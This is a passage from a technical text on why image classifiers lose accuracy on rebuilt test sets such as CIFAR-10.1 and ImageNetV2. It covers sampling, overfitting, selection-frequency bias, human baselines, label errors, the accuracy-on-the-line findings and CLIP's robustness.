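The sampling gap is the difference in accuracy due to chance in which images were drawn, and it is small here. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two.

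The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop in accuracy caused by overfitting to the old test set. For about a decade, researchers had tested designs on the same images and kept whatever scored well, so some of their progress might have been specific to those images. The most recent models had been through the most rounds of this selection. If overfitting were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, they should have lost much of their lead on new images. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

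This argument has limits because, as Recht and colleagues point out, overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same number of points would leave the ranking intact. Gaining more than one point on the new test for each point on the old one is also weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. If the new test doubled every model's error rate, each point gained on the old test would add two on the new one, so a gain of 1.7 leaves room for a little overfitting.

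Cross-validation provides more direct evidence. Recht and colleagues moved the old CIFAR-10 test images into the training data and tested on a fifth of the original training images instead. Researchers had not chosen their designs by accuracy on those images, so scores should have fallen if the designs were overfitted to the old test. One VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on each of the five possible fifths, about the same as on the old test and roughly nine points above its score on CIFAR-10.1. Overfitting to the test images therefore seems to explain very little of the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1. The convolutional networks shared many of their errors, so they may be too similar for researchers to fit the quirks of particular images by choosing between them.

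Several other possible causes also explain little of the drop in accuracy. About 800 of the 10,000 old test images are near-copies of training images, and the networks get almost all of these right. Leaving them out would lower a score of 93% only to 92.4%. Retuning a network's training settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. The new set has slightly too few ships, and correcting that added about 0.3 points to the weaker models' accuracy and nothing to the best model's.

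That leaves the distribution gap, which is the gap that a mixed-training comparison divides into a shift part and a difficulty part.

### Adding a thousand new images to the training data

Recht and colleagues added 1,010 of the new CIFAR-10 images to the 50,000 training images, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. They did this twice, with different random halves. The network scored 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

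For an accuracy near 85% on 1,011 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1011}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. Gains of 0.2 and 0.5 points are therefore indistinguishable from no gain at all. The same network scored 93.6% on the old test set, so of the 8.7 points it lost, the shift part is 0.2 or 0.5 and the difficulty part is 8.5 or 8.2. Even if sampling error had hidden a further gain of two standard errors, more than two thirds of the drop would remain.

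In 2018 Recht and colleagues took this as evidence that there was no large shift between the two sets. In their 2019 paper they added another reading that also fits the numbers, which is that there is a shift but the network was unable to learn the new distribution.

The network may also have had too few new images to learn from, since they made up only 2% of its training data. In Camelyon17, a similar share from a single slide recovered about half of the drop, but a hospital's staining changes all of its slides in much the same way, so a network can learn the change from a small sample. If CIFAR-10.1 has more pictures with awkward poses or half-hidden animals, each may be awkward in its own way, and training on a thousand of them would help little with the next thousand. Adding too few examples can be misleading, as it was in SCAN, where it made an easy word look very hard.

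Lu, Nott and colleagues published a larger sample, CIFAR-10.2, with their paper *Harder or Different?* It has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Like CIFAR-10.1, it comes from Tiny Images, but different annotators chose the pictures. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes the shift in both sets to changes in how annotators selected the images.

CIFAR-10.2 has enough training images for a comparison that CIFAR-10.1 is too small to support. A researcher can train one network on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and another on the 10,000 from CIFAR-10.2, then test each on both test sets. If the new images are different but no harder, each network should do best on images from its own source, whereas if they are harder, both networks should do worse on the new test. The results could also be mixed, or the new training images could be less useful because more of their labels are wrong,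 so the labels are worth checking too.

*Deephys* (2023) provides some evidence for the last point. It compares what individual neurons in a network respond to in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. The neurons responded to nearly the same things in both, one to dogs and another to planes, for example, so the new images contain little that is unfamiliar. Yet performance was about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2. Many of the images that the network confused were mislabelled or difficult, more than in CIFAR-10. This supports the view that the new set is harder, although the evidence comes from inspecting examples, not from counting wrong labels.

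### Telling old images from new ones

If the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets came from identical distributions, nobody could do better than guess which set an image came from. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the sets apart, using 3,200 images, half from each. The best network correctly identified the source of 53.1% of another 800 images, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

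This does not show that the sets are equally hard. Suppose that 7% of the old images and 15% of the new ones are hard to make out, roughly the VGG network's error rates, and that the sets differ in no other way. The best way to guess which set an image came from is then to call every hard image new and every other image old, which is right only 54% of the time. A difference large enough to double a model's errors can therefore be very hard to detect from individual images.

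Methods that compare whole samples are more sensitive. In *AutoSciDACT*, Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 to reduce each image to four numbers, so that images of the same class are close together and images of different classes are far apart. They then compared 1,500 images from CIFAR-10.1 with 8,500 from the old test set, and repeated this 500 times with new random samples. To find out how much difference chance alone produces, they ran the same comparison with 1,500 old images in place of the new ones.

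The method has a setting for how fine a difference it looks for. At the least sensitive of the six values tested, the difference was 2.2 standard deviations beyond what chance would produce, and at each of the others it was more than 10. Artificial images from a model trained on CIFAR-10 differed from the old test set by at most about 2.3 standard deviations. By this measure, the generated images resemble CIFAR-10 more closely than real images that people selected using the original procedure do.

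CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 therefore have different distributions. This does not show that CIFAR-10.1 is harder, since a set of unusually clear photographs would also fail this test. The four numbers come from a network trained to separate the classes, so an image it cannot classify will probably land between the clusters. The test may therefore be detecting the same confusing images that lower the accuracy, in which case it adds little to what the accuracy drop already showed.

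Statisticians now use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 as a standard benchmark for methods that detect differences between samples, as in *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) and *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026). In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), detection improved when the test used more CIFAR-10 images than the roughly 2,000 available in CIFAR-10.1. None of these tests requires a model to classify images correctly, so they cannot show how much of a drop in accuracy is due to distribution shift and how much to harder images.

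### How many workers pick the picture

Difficulty can be studied more closely in ImageNetV2 because Recht and colleagues recorded how people responded to each candidate picture. They showed each grid of 48 pictures to at least ten workers, along with the name and definition of a class, and asked them to click on every picture that showed it. The *selection frequency* of a picture is the share of those workers who clicked on it. A photograph of a throne in plain view might get 100%, while one in which the throne is hard to recognise might get 40%.

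The grids also contained pictures from the original ImageNet, so Recht and colleagues could estimate the selection frequencies of the old test images. They then built three new test sets, with ten pictures per class in each, using different rules:

| Rule | Pictures chosen | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies as the old images of the class | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
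| Threshold0.7 | Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The changes from the old test set are averages over all models.

All three sets come from the same pool of Flickr pictures, and Recht and colleagues removed wrongly labelled ones by hand. Even so, accuracy differs by about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest set, about as large as the spread among all the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and the small networks designed to match it. The name ImageNetV2 usually refers to the matched set, because that set was meant to be the faithful copy.

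The models in the table did worse on the Threshold0.7 images than on the old test images, although the Threshold0.7 images should have been much easier. Their average selection frequency was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the old test images in the same experiment.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself made ImageNetV2 harder. They explain this with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. We toss each coin ten times and keep the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as those from pile A, but if we toss them again, they will land heads only about half the time. The original tosses can't show this difference because we used them to choose the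 coins.

A selection frequency based on ten workers is similarly a record of ten noisy trials. The pictures in ImageNet had already been through one round of selection, while the Flickr pool contained many poor ones. In an invented example, 90% of workers click on a clear picture and 50% on a murky one, and 90% of the old pictures are clear but only half of the pool. Among pictures that exactly seven of ten workers clicked, 82% of the old ones are then clear, compared with 33% of the pool's. Matching on a score of seven would therefore replace mostly clear pictures with mostly murky ones.

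More workers would reduce the problem but not remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the matched set mixes pictures that have the intended spread of true frequencies with pictures that are effectively unfiltered. In their illustrative curves, the unfiltered share with $n$ workers is $4/(n+4)$, or 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture and with old and new pictures mixed in the same grids. They found 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had found. Both figures are higher, probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record and paid them more. These changes should hardly affect the comparison between the two sets, because the workers could not tell which set a picture came from.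 The new pictures were less recognisable than the old ones, by about five points.

The original data also support this. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected with noisier matching. When they held out some workers' answers, the answers used for matching overstated the chosen pictures' selection frequency by two to three points relative to the held-out answers.

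To see how much of the accuracy drop this explains, they weighted the new pictures so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones, then recalculated each model's accuracy. A direct calculation with 40 workers still has some of the same bias, so they corrected it in two ways. The jackknife estimates the bias from how the result changes when one worker's answer is left out. The other method fits a model to the true frequencies, treating each worker's choice as the toss of a weighted coin.

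| Calculation | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| As first measured | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Weighted by 40 workers' answers | 5.7 |
| With the jackknife correction | 4.6 |
| With the model of true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

By the last estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from a larger share of pictures that fewer people recognise. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, these points fall in the category for hard but familiar kinds of examples becoming more common.

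Even the remaining 3.6 points may be partly an artefact. Some workers click more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction doesn't account for. Standards may also have changed between the two experiments. The old images had passed the original workers' standards and were then measured by the new workers' standards, while the new images had to meet only the new standards. But the remainder could also include some overfitting. After the correction, each point gained on the old test corresponds to 1.01 points on the new one (±0.09), so ImageNet no longer shows the larger gain on the new test that Recht and colleagues had cited against overfitting, though it still shows no sign of diminishing returns.

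Engstrom and colleagues did not retrain any models; their result concerns what is in the test set. A network trained on more images with low selection frequencies might do better on such images. If so, part of the 8.1 points would count as distribution shift.

### People who take both tests

Another way to judge difficulty is to give the tests to people. A person is a predictor, so the irreducible error on a set of images cannot exceed a person's error rate, apart from sampling error.

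Recht and colleagues ran a small human comparison on CIFAR-10. Nine graduate students labelled the images that models most often got wrong, 500 from the old test set and 115 from the new one, without knowing which set each image came from. They averaged 77% on the old images and 78% on the new. These scores suggest that the new images were no harder for people, but the experiment covered only about 5% of each set. The VGG network got 15% of the new images wrong and 7% of the old, so many of its additional mistakes must have been on images that the students never saw.

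Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Five of them spent months learning the 1,000 classes, which include 118 breeds of dog. They wrote a guide to 431 of the classes and consulted a dog-show judge. They then labelled 1,000 original ImageNet images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order, with 100 training pictures of each class for reference.

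An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture. Three of the five people had earlier reviewed 182,597 predictions by 72 models to decide which labels were acceptable, so they had seen the test images before, though not for six months. Persons D and E had never seen them.

| | All images, old | All images, new | Objects only, old | Objects only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
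| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Each person's overall scores on the two sets differ by at most a point, while the models in the full experiment lose 5 to 8 points. With 1,000 images in each set, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard error of about one point. The five people labelled the same images, so averaging their scores doesn't remove much of that error. People's accuracy could therefore drop by a point or two, but a drop as large as the models' is very unlikely.

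The results for objects are the most useful for estimating irreducible error, because mistakes between similar dog breeds mostly reflect a lack of expertise. Person C misclassified only 0.2% of the new object images, so the irreducible error on them is probably no more than about 1%. FixRes, which had trained on a billion Instagram images, misclassified 10.9% of them. Nearly all of those mistakes could have been avoided using the information in the images.

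The same five people helped decide which answers were acceptable, and after the test they helped judge their own answers, which may have raised their scores. They tried to prevent this by mixing their answers with the models' and hiding who had given each one. Any remaining advantage should apply to both test sets, so it cannot easily explain why people did equally well on them.

### Less obvious, but still recognisable

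Engstrom and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the new test set's pictures being less recognisable, while Shankar and colleagues describe it as a failure of robustness in the models. Their measurements are compatible because they asked people to do different things. Engstrom's Mechanical Turk workers scanned 48 pictures at a time for a few cents, while Shankar's trained labellers spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture and up to 40 minutes on the hardest. A worker may miss a half-hidden throne that a trained labeller could identify.

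The labellers' working times support this account. They needed a minute or less for 756 of the old images but only 714 of the new ones, a difference slightly larger than chance would usually produce. So the new images seem to have been a little harder for people too, but people could compensate by taking longer, whereas a standard network uses the same amount of computation on every image. On the images that people labelled quickly, FixRes scored 96.2% on the old set and 92.3% on the new, a drop of 3.9 points. Its drop on all the images was 5.9 points, so leaving out those that took people longest removes about a third of it.

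The irreducible error is therefore about the same in the old and new ImageNet sets, at least for objects, but the new images are harder for the networks. It is less clear whether networks could learn to handle them. FixRes had about a thousand times as many training pictures as a standard ImageNet model and still lost 5.9 points, so more data of the usual kind is not enough. The only direct test here, training on the new kind of picture, used one small network and about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

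The two corrections can't be combined by simple arithmetic. Engstrom and colleagues started from a drop of 11.7 points, scored against ImageNet's single label per picture. Shankar and colleagues accepted several labels per picture but did not adjust for selection frequency. Pictures with low selection frequencies may often be ones where something other than the labelled object is more prominent, so the corrections probably overlap.

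### Wrong labels and several right ones

Label errors limit any accuracy score, but they can cause a drop between two test sets only if the errors differ in frequency or in their effect on the models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's original test set are wrong, and at least 3.3% on average across ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then asked people to check them, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

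Recht and colleagues reviewed their new ImageNet images by hand to remove mistakes, so ImageNetV2 may well have fewer wrong labels than the original. If so, wrong labels would have made the accuracy drop look smaller than it is.

Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2% of the old images they reviewed had more than one correct label. One photograph of a bride and groom in front of a picket fence is officially labelled "picket fence", so a model that answers "groom" gets it wrong under the usual scoring. Accepting every valid label raised the models' scores on the old test by a median of 8.9 points. It also cut the drop on the new set from 11 points or more to between 5 and 8, so some of the original drop came from reasonable answers that did not match the official label.

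This problem grows as models improve, because disputed labels make up more of the mistakes that remain. *When does dough become a bagel?* examines the errors of models that score about 97% when several labels can count as correct. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were not mistakes, although 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. At that accuracy, using the error rate to estimate intrinsic difficulty would give a figure almost twice as high as it should be.

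A rebuilt test set also cannot easily reveal overfitting to the labelling procedure. *Are we done with ImageNet?* reports new labels for the original test images, collected by a more careful procedure. The gains of recent models were substantially smaller under these labels than under the original ones. The models may have learned quirks of the original procedure, such as which of several objects in an image usually determines the label. Recht and colleagues copied that procedure as closely as they could, so a model that had learned its quirks would have kept much of the advantage on their new images.

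## Accuracy on familiar and shifted data across hundreds of models

Image classifiers ranked almost the same on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets as on the originals, although all of them lost accuracy. Two larger studies examined whether other shifts have such regular effects. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, from new collections of photographs to artificial blur and fog. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests.

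### One line for many models

Both studies plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis. For many shifts, the points lie very close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | $R^2$ |
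|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, pictures from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pre-trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

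Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The theory does not predict this, because the bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits how far accuracy can fall but allows models with the same ID accuracy to differ widely on new data.

The lines are straightest on the *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. Converting the CIFAR-10 results of Recht and colleagues shows how well it works:

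| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Points lost | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The weakest model loses four times as many points as the strongest, but on the probit scale all four lose nearly the same amount.

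### Effective robustness

If accuracy on shifted data depends mostly on accuracy on familiar data, a technique that raises both may not address the shift itself. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on familiar data to 75% on shifted data with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is only one point better on the shifted data, though it is ten points better on the familiar data.

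To separate the two kinds of improvement, they fitted a line to 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, using a scale much like the probit. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard accuracy of $x$. The model's *effective robustness* is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

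A model on the line scores zero, and a model above it scores more than zero.

A model can also rise above the line by getting worse, as Miller and colleagues point out. Suppose the VGG network guesses at random on half of the images. With ten classes, its accuracy falls to 51.5% on CIFAR-10 and 47.5% on CIFAR-10.1. A model with 51.5% on CIFAR-10 should score only about 34% on CIFAR-10.1 if it loses 0.45 on the probit scale like the others, so guessing gives the network an effective robustness of about 13 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change a technique makes to a model's accuracy on the shifted data. In this example it is −37 points.

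Few techniques did well on both effective and relative robustness. Networks trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in a test on neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50 networks trained this way had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Robustness to artificial corruptions such as noise and blur was only weakly correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 ($r = 0.24$).

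Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### Skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues proposed a simple model that could produce a line, but stressed that it may not be the true explanation. In the model, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each classifier has a skill $s$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. Difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

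To find a classifier's accuracy, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $\tau$. Then $\Phi(s - \tau)$ is the probability that $Z \le s - \tau$, or equivalently that $Z + \tau \le s$. The sum $Z + \tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right).$$

For example, let $\sigma = 1$ and let the mean difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5:

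| Skill | Accuracy at mean difficulty 0 | Accuracy at mean difficulty 0.5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.8% | 12.2 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 6.5 |

The better classifier loses less accuracy on the harder test, so its lead grows from 16 points to 22. Each point gained on the easier test therefore corresponds to about 1.35 points on the harder one, similar to the pattern Recht and colleagues found.

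With two test sets, writing $a_1$ and $a_2$ for a classifier's accuracy on each, we can eliminate $s$ to get

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_2) = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + 1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}},$$

which is a straight line on the probit scale. A slope of 1 means that the difficulties have the same spread in both sets. The four CIFAR-10 classifiers fit this case, with a rise in mean difficulty of about 0.64 if $\sigma = 1$. A harder test can therefore produce the line by itself, without any classifier having learned a pattern that fails on new data.

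### The same line from a shift alone

A line can also appear when the new test is no harder. Miller and colleagues analysed a problem with two equally common classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Inputs from the training distribution scatter around the point $y\boldsymbol{\mu}$ in $d$ dimensions, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift moves the class centres from $\pm\boldsymbol{\mu}$ to $\pm(\alpha\boldsymbol{\mu} + \beta\boldsymbol{\Delta})$, where $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ is a random vector of length 1, and multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$.

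A linear classifier looks at the input along one direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, which we can also take to have length 1. Its accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_1) = \frac{\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}{\sigma}, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(a_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_1) + \frac{\beta\,\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The last term is therefore close to zero for a classifier trained without knowledge of the shift, which leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

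If $\alpha = 0.6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert$, the new class centres are as far apart as the old ones, because $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, so the best possible accuracy is unchanged. When $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert = 2\sigma$, it is 97.7% on both distributions. But a classifier with 97.7% accuracy on the training distribution falls to 88.5% on the new one, and one with 84.1% falls to 72.6%. Both could recover the whole loss by training on the new distribution.

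The skill-and-difficulty model gives exactly the same line if mean difficulty stays at zero while $\sigma$ rises from 1 to 2.13, so no plot of the two accuracies can distinguish these cases. $\tau$ also depends on more than the image, since an image may be difficult only because the training data contained nothing like it.

The line relating models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data is nearly as precise for the FMoW satellite images as for ImageNetV2. Yet in the mixed-training comparison by Koh and colleagues, most of the drop in the worst region's accuracy disappeared when training included later images.

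Models that never trained on the familiar data provide better evidence of whether a drop in accuracy comes from the model or from a harder test. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without further training, restricting their answers to the CIFAR-10 classes. The networks' training gave them no advantage on either set. Their accuracy fell less between the two sets than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it was still lower on CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 training causes part of the usual drop and that the new pictures are also harder for current methods. For ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues rely on the finding that people do about equally well on the old and new images. That finding, unlike the linear trend across models, is a reason to blame the models for the drop.

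### Scoring the difficulty of each image

Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tried to measure difficulty directly. They trained several ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points and averaged the probabilities that the networks gave to each class. If $p_t^j(x)$ is the average probability of class $j$ for image $x$ after $t$ passes through the training data, the image's *confusion score* is

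$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\sum_{j} p_t^j(x)\log p_t^j(x)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It is zero when all the networks are certain of the same class, 0.69 when they are split evenly between two classes, and 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. The score averages this entropy over training, so images that the networks learn to classify early get low scores. Computing the score doesn't require labels for the test images.

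| Test set | Mean confusion score | Accuracy of ResNet-18 after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

To predict a model's accuracy on a new test set, Şimşek and colleagues sorted the old test images into 40 groups by score, measured the model's accuracy in each group, and reweighted the groups to match the new set. The predictions followed a line and were closest to the actual accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, so most of the drop there seems to come from a larger share of confusing images. Engstrom and colleagues had earlier used a similar method on ImageNetV2, based on how often people selected each picture.

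But the networks that assign the scores were trained on CIFAR-10, so an image can score high because it is unfamiliar as well as because it is unclear. Many of the high-scoring images have unusual backgrounds or colours, and might be easy for networks trained on more varied data. The score also misses confident mistakes. Planes over the sea get low scores because the networks consistently classify them as ships, and some mislabelled pictures get low scores because the networks consistently predict the true class. This may be why the method did worst on CINIC-10, which has the most wrong labels. The predictions were also too low when the scores came from very early in training, and too high when they came from late in training.

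### Shifts without a line

Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on shifted data. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies at the new one ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This spread remained after averaging over ten training runs, so the chance variation between runs that D'Amour and colleagues studied does not fully explain it.

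Another exception is CIFAR-10 with random noise added independently to each pixel, where $R^2$ was only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, and independent noise disrupts that structure. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their theory had suggested.

A deliberately hard test can also produce a bent line when accuracy on it is plotted against accuracy on familiar data. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 network got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on these pictures. Above that level, each point gained on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

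Sometimes the model that does better on familiar data does worse on shifted data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation on three text datasets, using three kinds of artificial shortcut for each. In all nine cases, ordinary training scored higher on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but invariant risk minimisation scored higher when the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer in testing, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

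Greater difficulty on a single scale cannot cause such a reversal, because in the skill-and-difficulty model a more skilled classifier is more accurate on every test, whatever the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A clear reversal therefore shows that the two tests measure different skills. A straight line is compatible with a shift, a harder test or both.

Reversals also make accuracy harder to forecast without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current forecasting methods fail when the groups in the data have strong spurious correlations, but not when the groups are ordinary image categories.

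### CLIP above the line

OpenAI's CLIP (2021) was the first clear success on several natural shifts. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. To classify a picture, it compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the best match, so it needs no ImageNet training. Accuracy drops by about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 for CLIP models, compared with about 12 for most models trained on ImageNet.

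Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They ruled out training set size because earlier experiments had shown that more data from the same source moves models along the line. To test the effect of training captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. A CLIP-style model trained on these pictures and captions was no more robust than an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures. Changing the phrases used in testing raised effective robustness only when it lowered accuracy, an effect random guessing also has. Training on ImageNet with objectives of the same type as CLIP's, which pull matching pairs together and push others apart, gave little or no benefit.

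Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training pictures are more diverse than ImageNet's. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without their captions, then taught it the ImageNet classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. Both were well above the line for models trained on ImageNet.

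*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that the term "in-distribution" is natural only when a model has trained on data from the distribution in question. CLIP's training distribution is not ImageNet, so some of CLIP's height above the line may reflect the lack of any bias towards ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report figures consistent with this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*. When they added ImageNet's training pictures to CLIP's data, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 68.7% on ImageNet and from 54.2% to 59.7% on ImageNetV2, so the drop between the two grew from 8 points to 9. This is weak evidence, because it is a difference of only one point between two training runs.

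### Diverse pictures or familiar ones

CLIP may also do well on "unusual" tests because its training data contain similar pictures. ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, consists of black-and-white drawings of objects from the ImageNet classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 3.1% of these drawings in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

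They tested this explanation by retraining CLIP without the images closest to the test drawings. From a training set of 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet, they removed the 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test drawing than any ImageNet image was. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while the line for ImageNet models predicts about 14% at the same ImageNet accuracy. The closest matches therefore accounted for only about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of effective robustness.

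However, removing the closest matches leaves many other drawings in the data, and even a dissimilar one may help, as a drawing of a cat may help with a drawing of a dog. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. At least 6.4% of the images in a version of the earlier study's filtered data, or about 12 million, were still renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images classified as photographs. This model did markedly worse on renditions, which they take as evidence that CLIP's earlier success came largely from seeing renditions in training. Its effective robustness hardly changed on shifts between different kinds of photograph.

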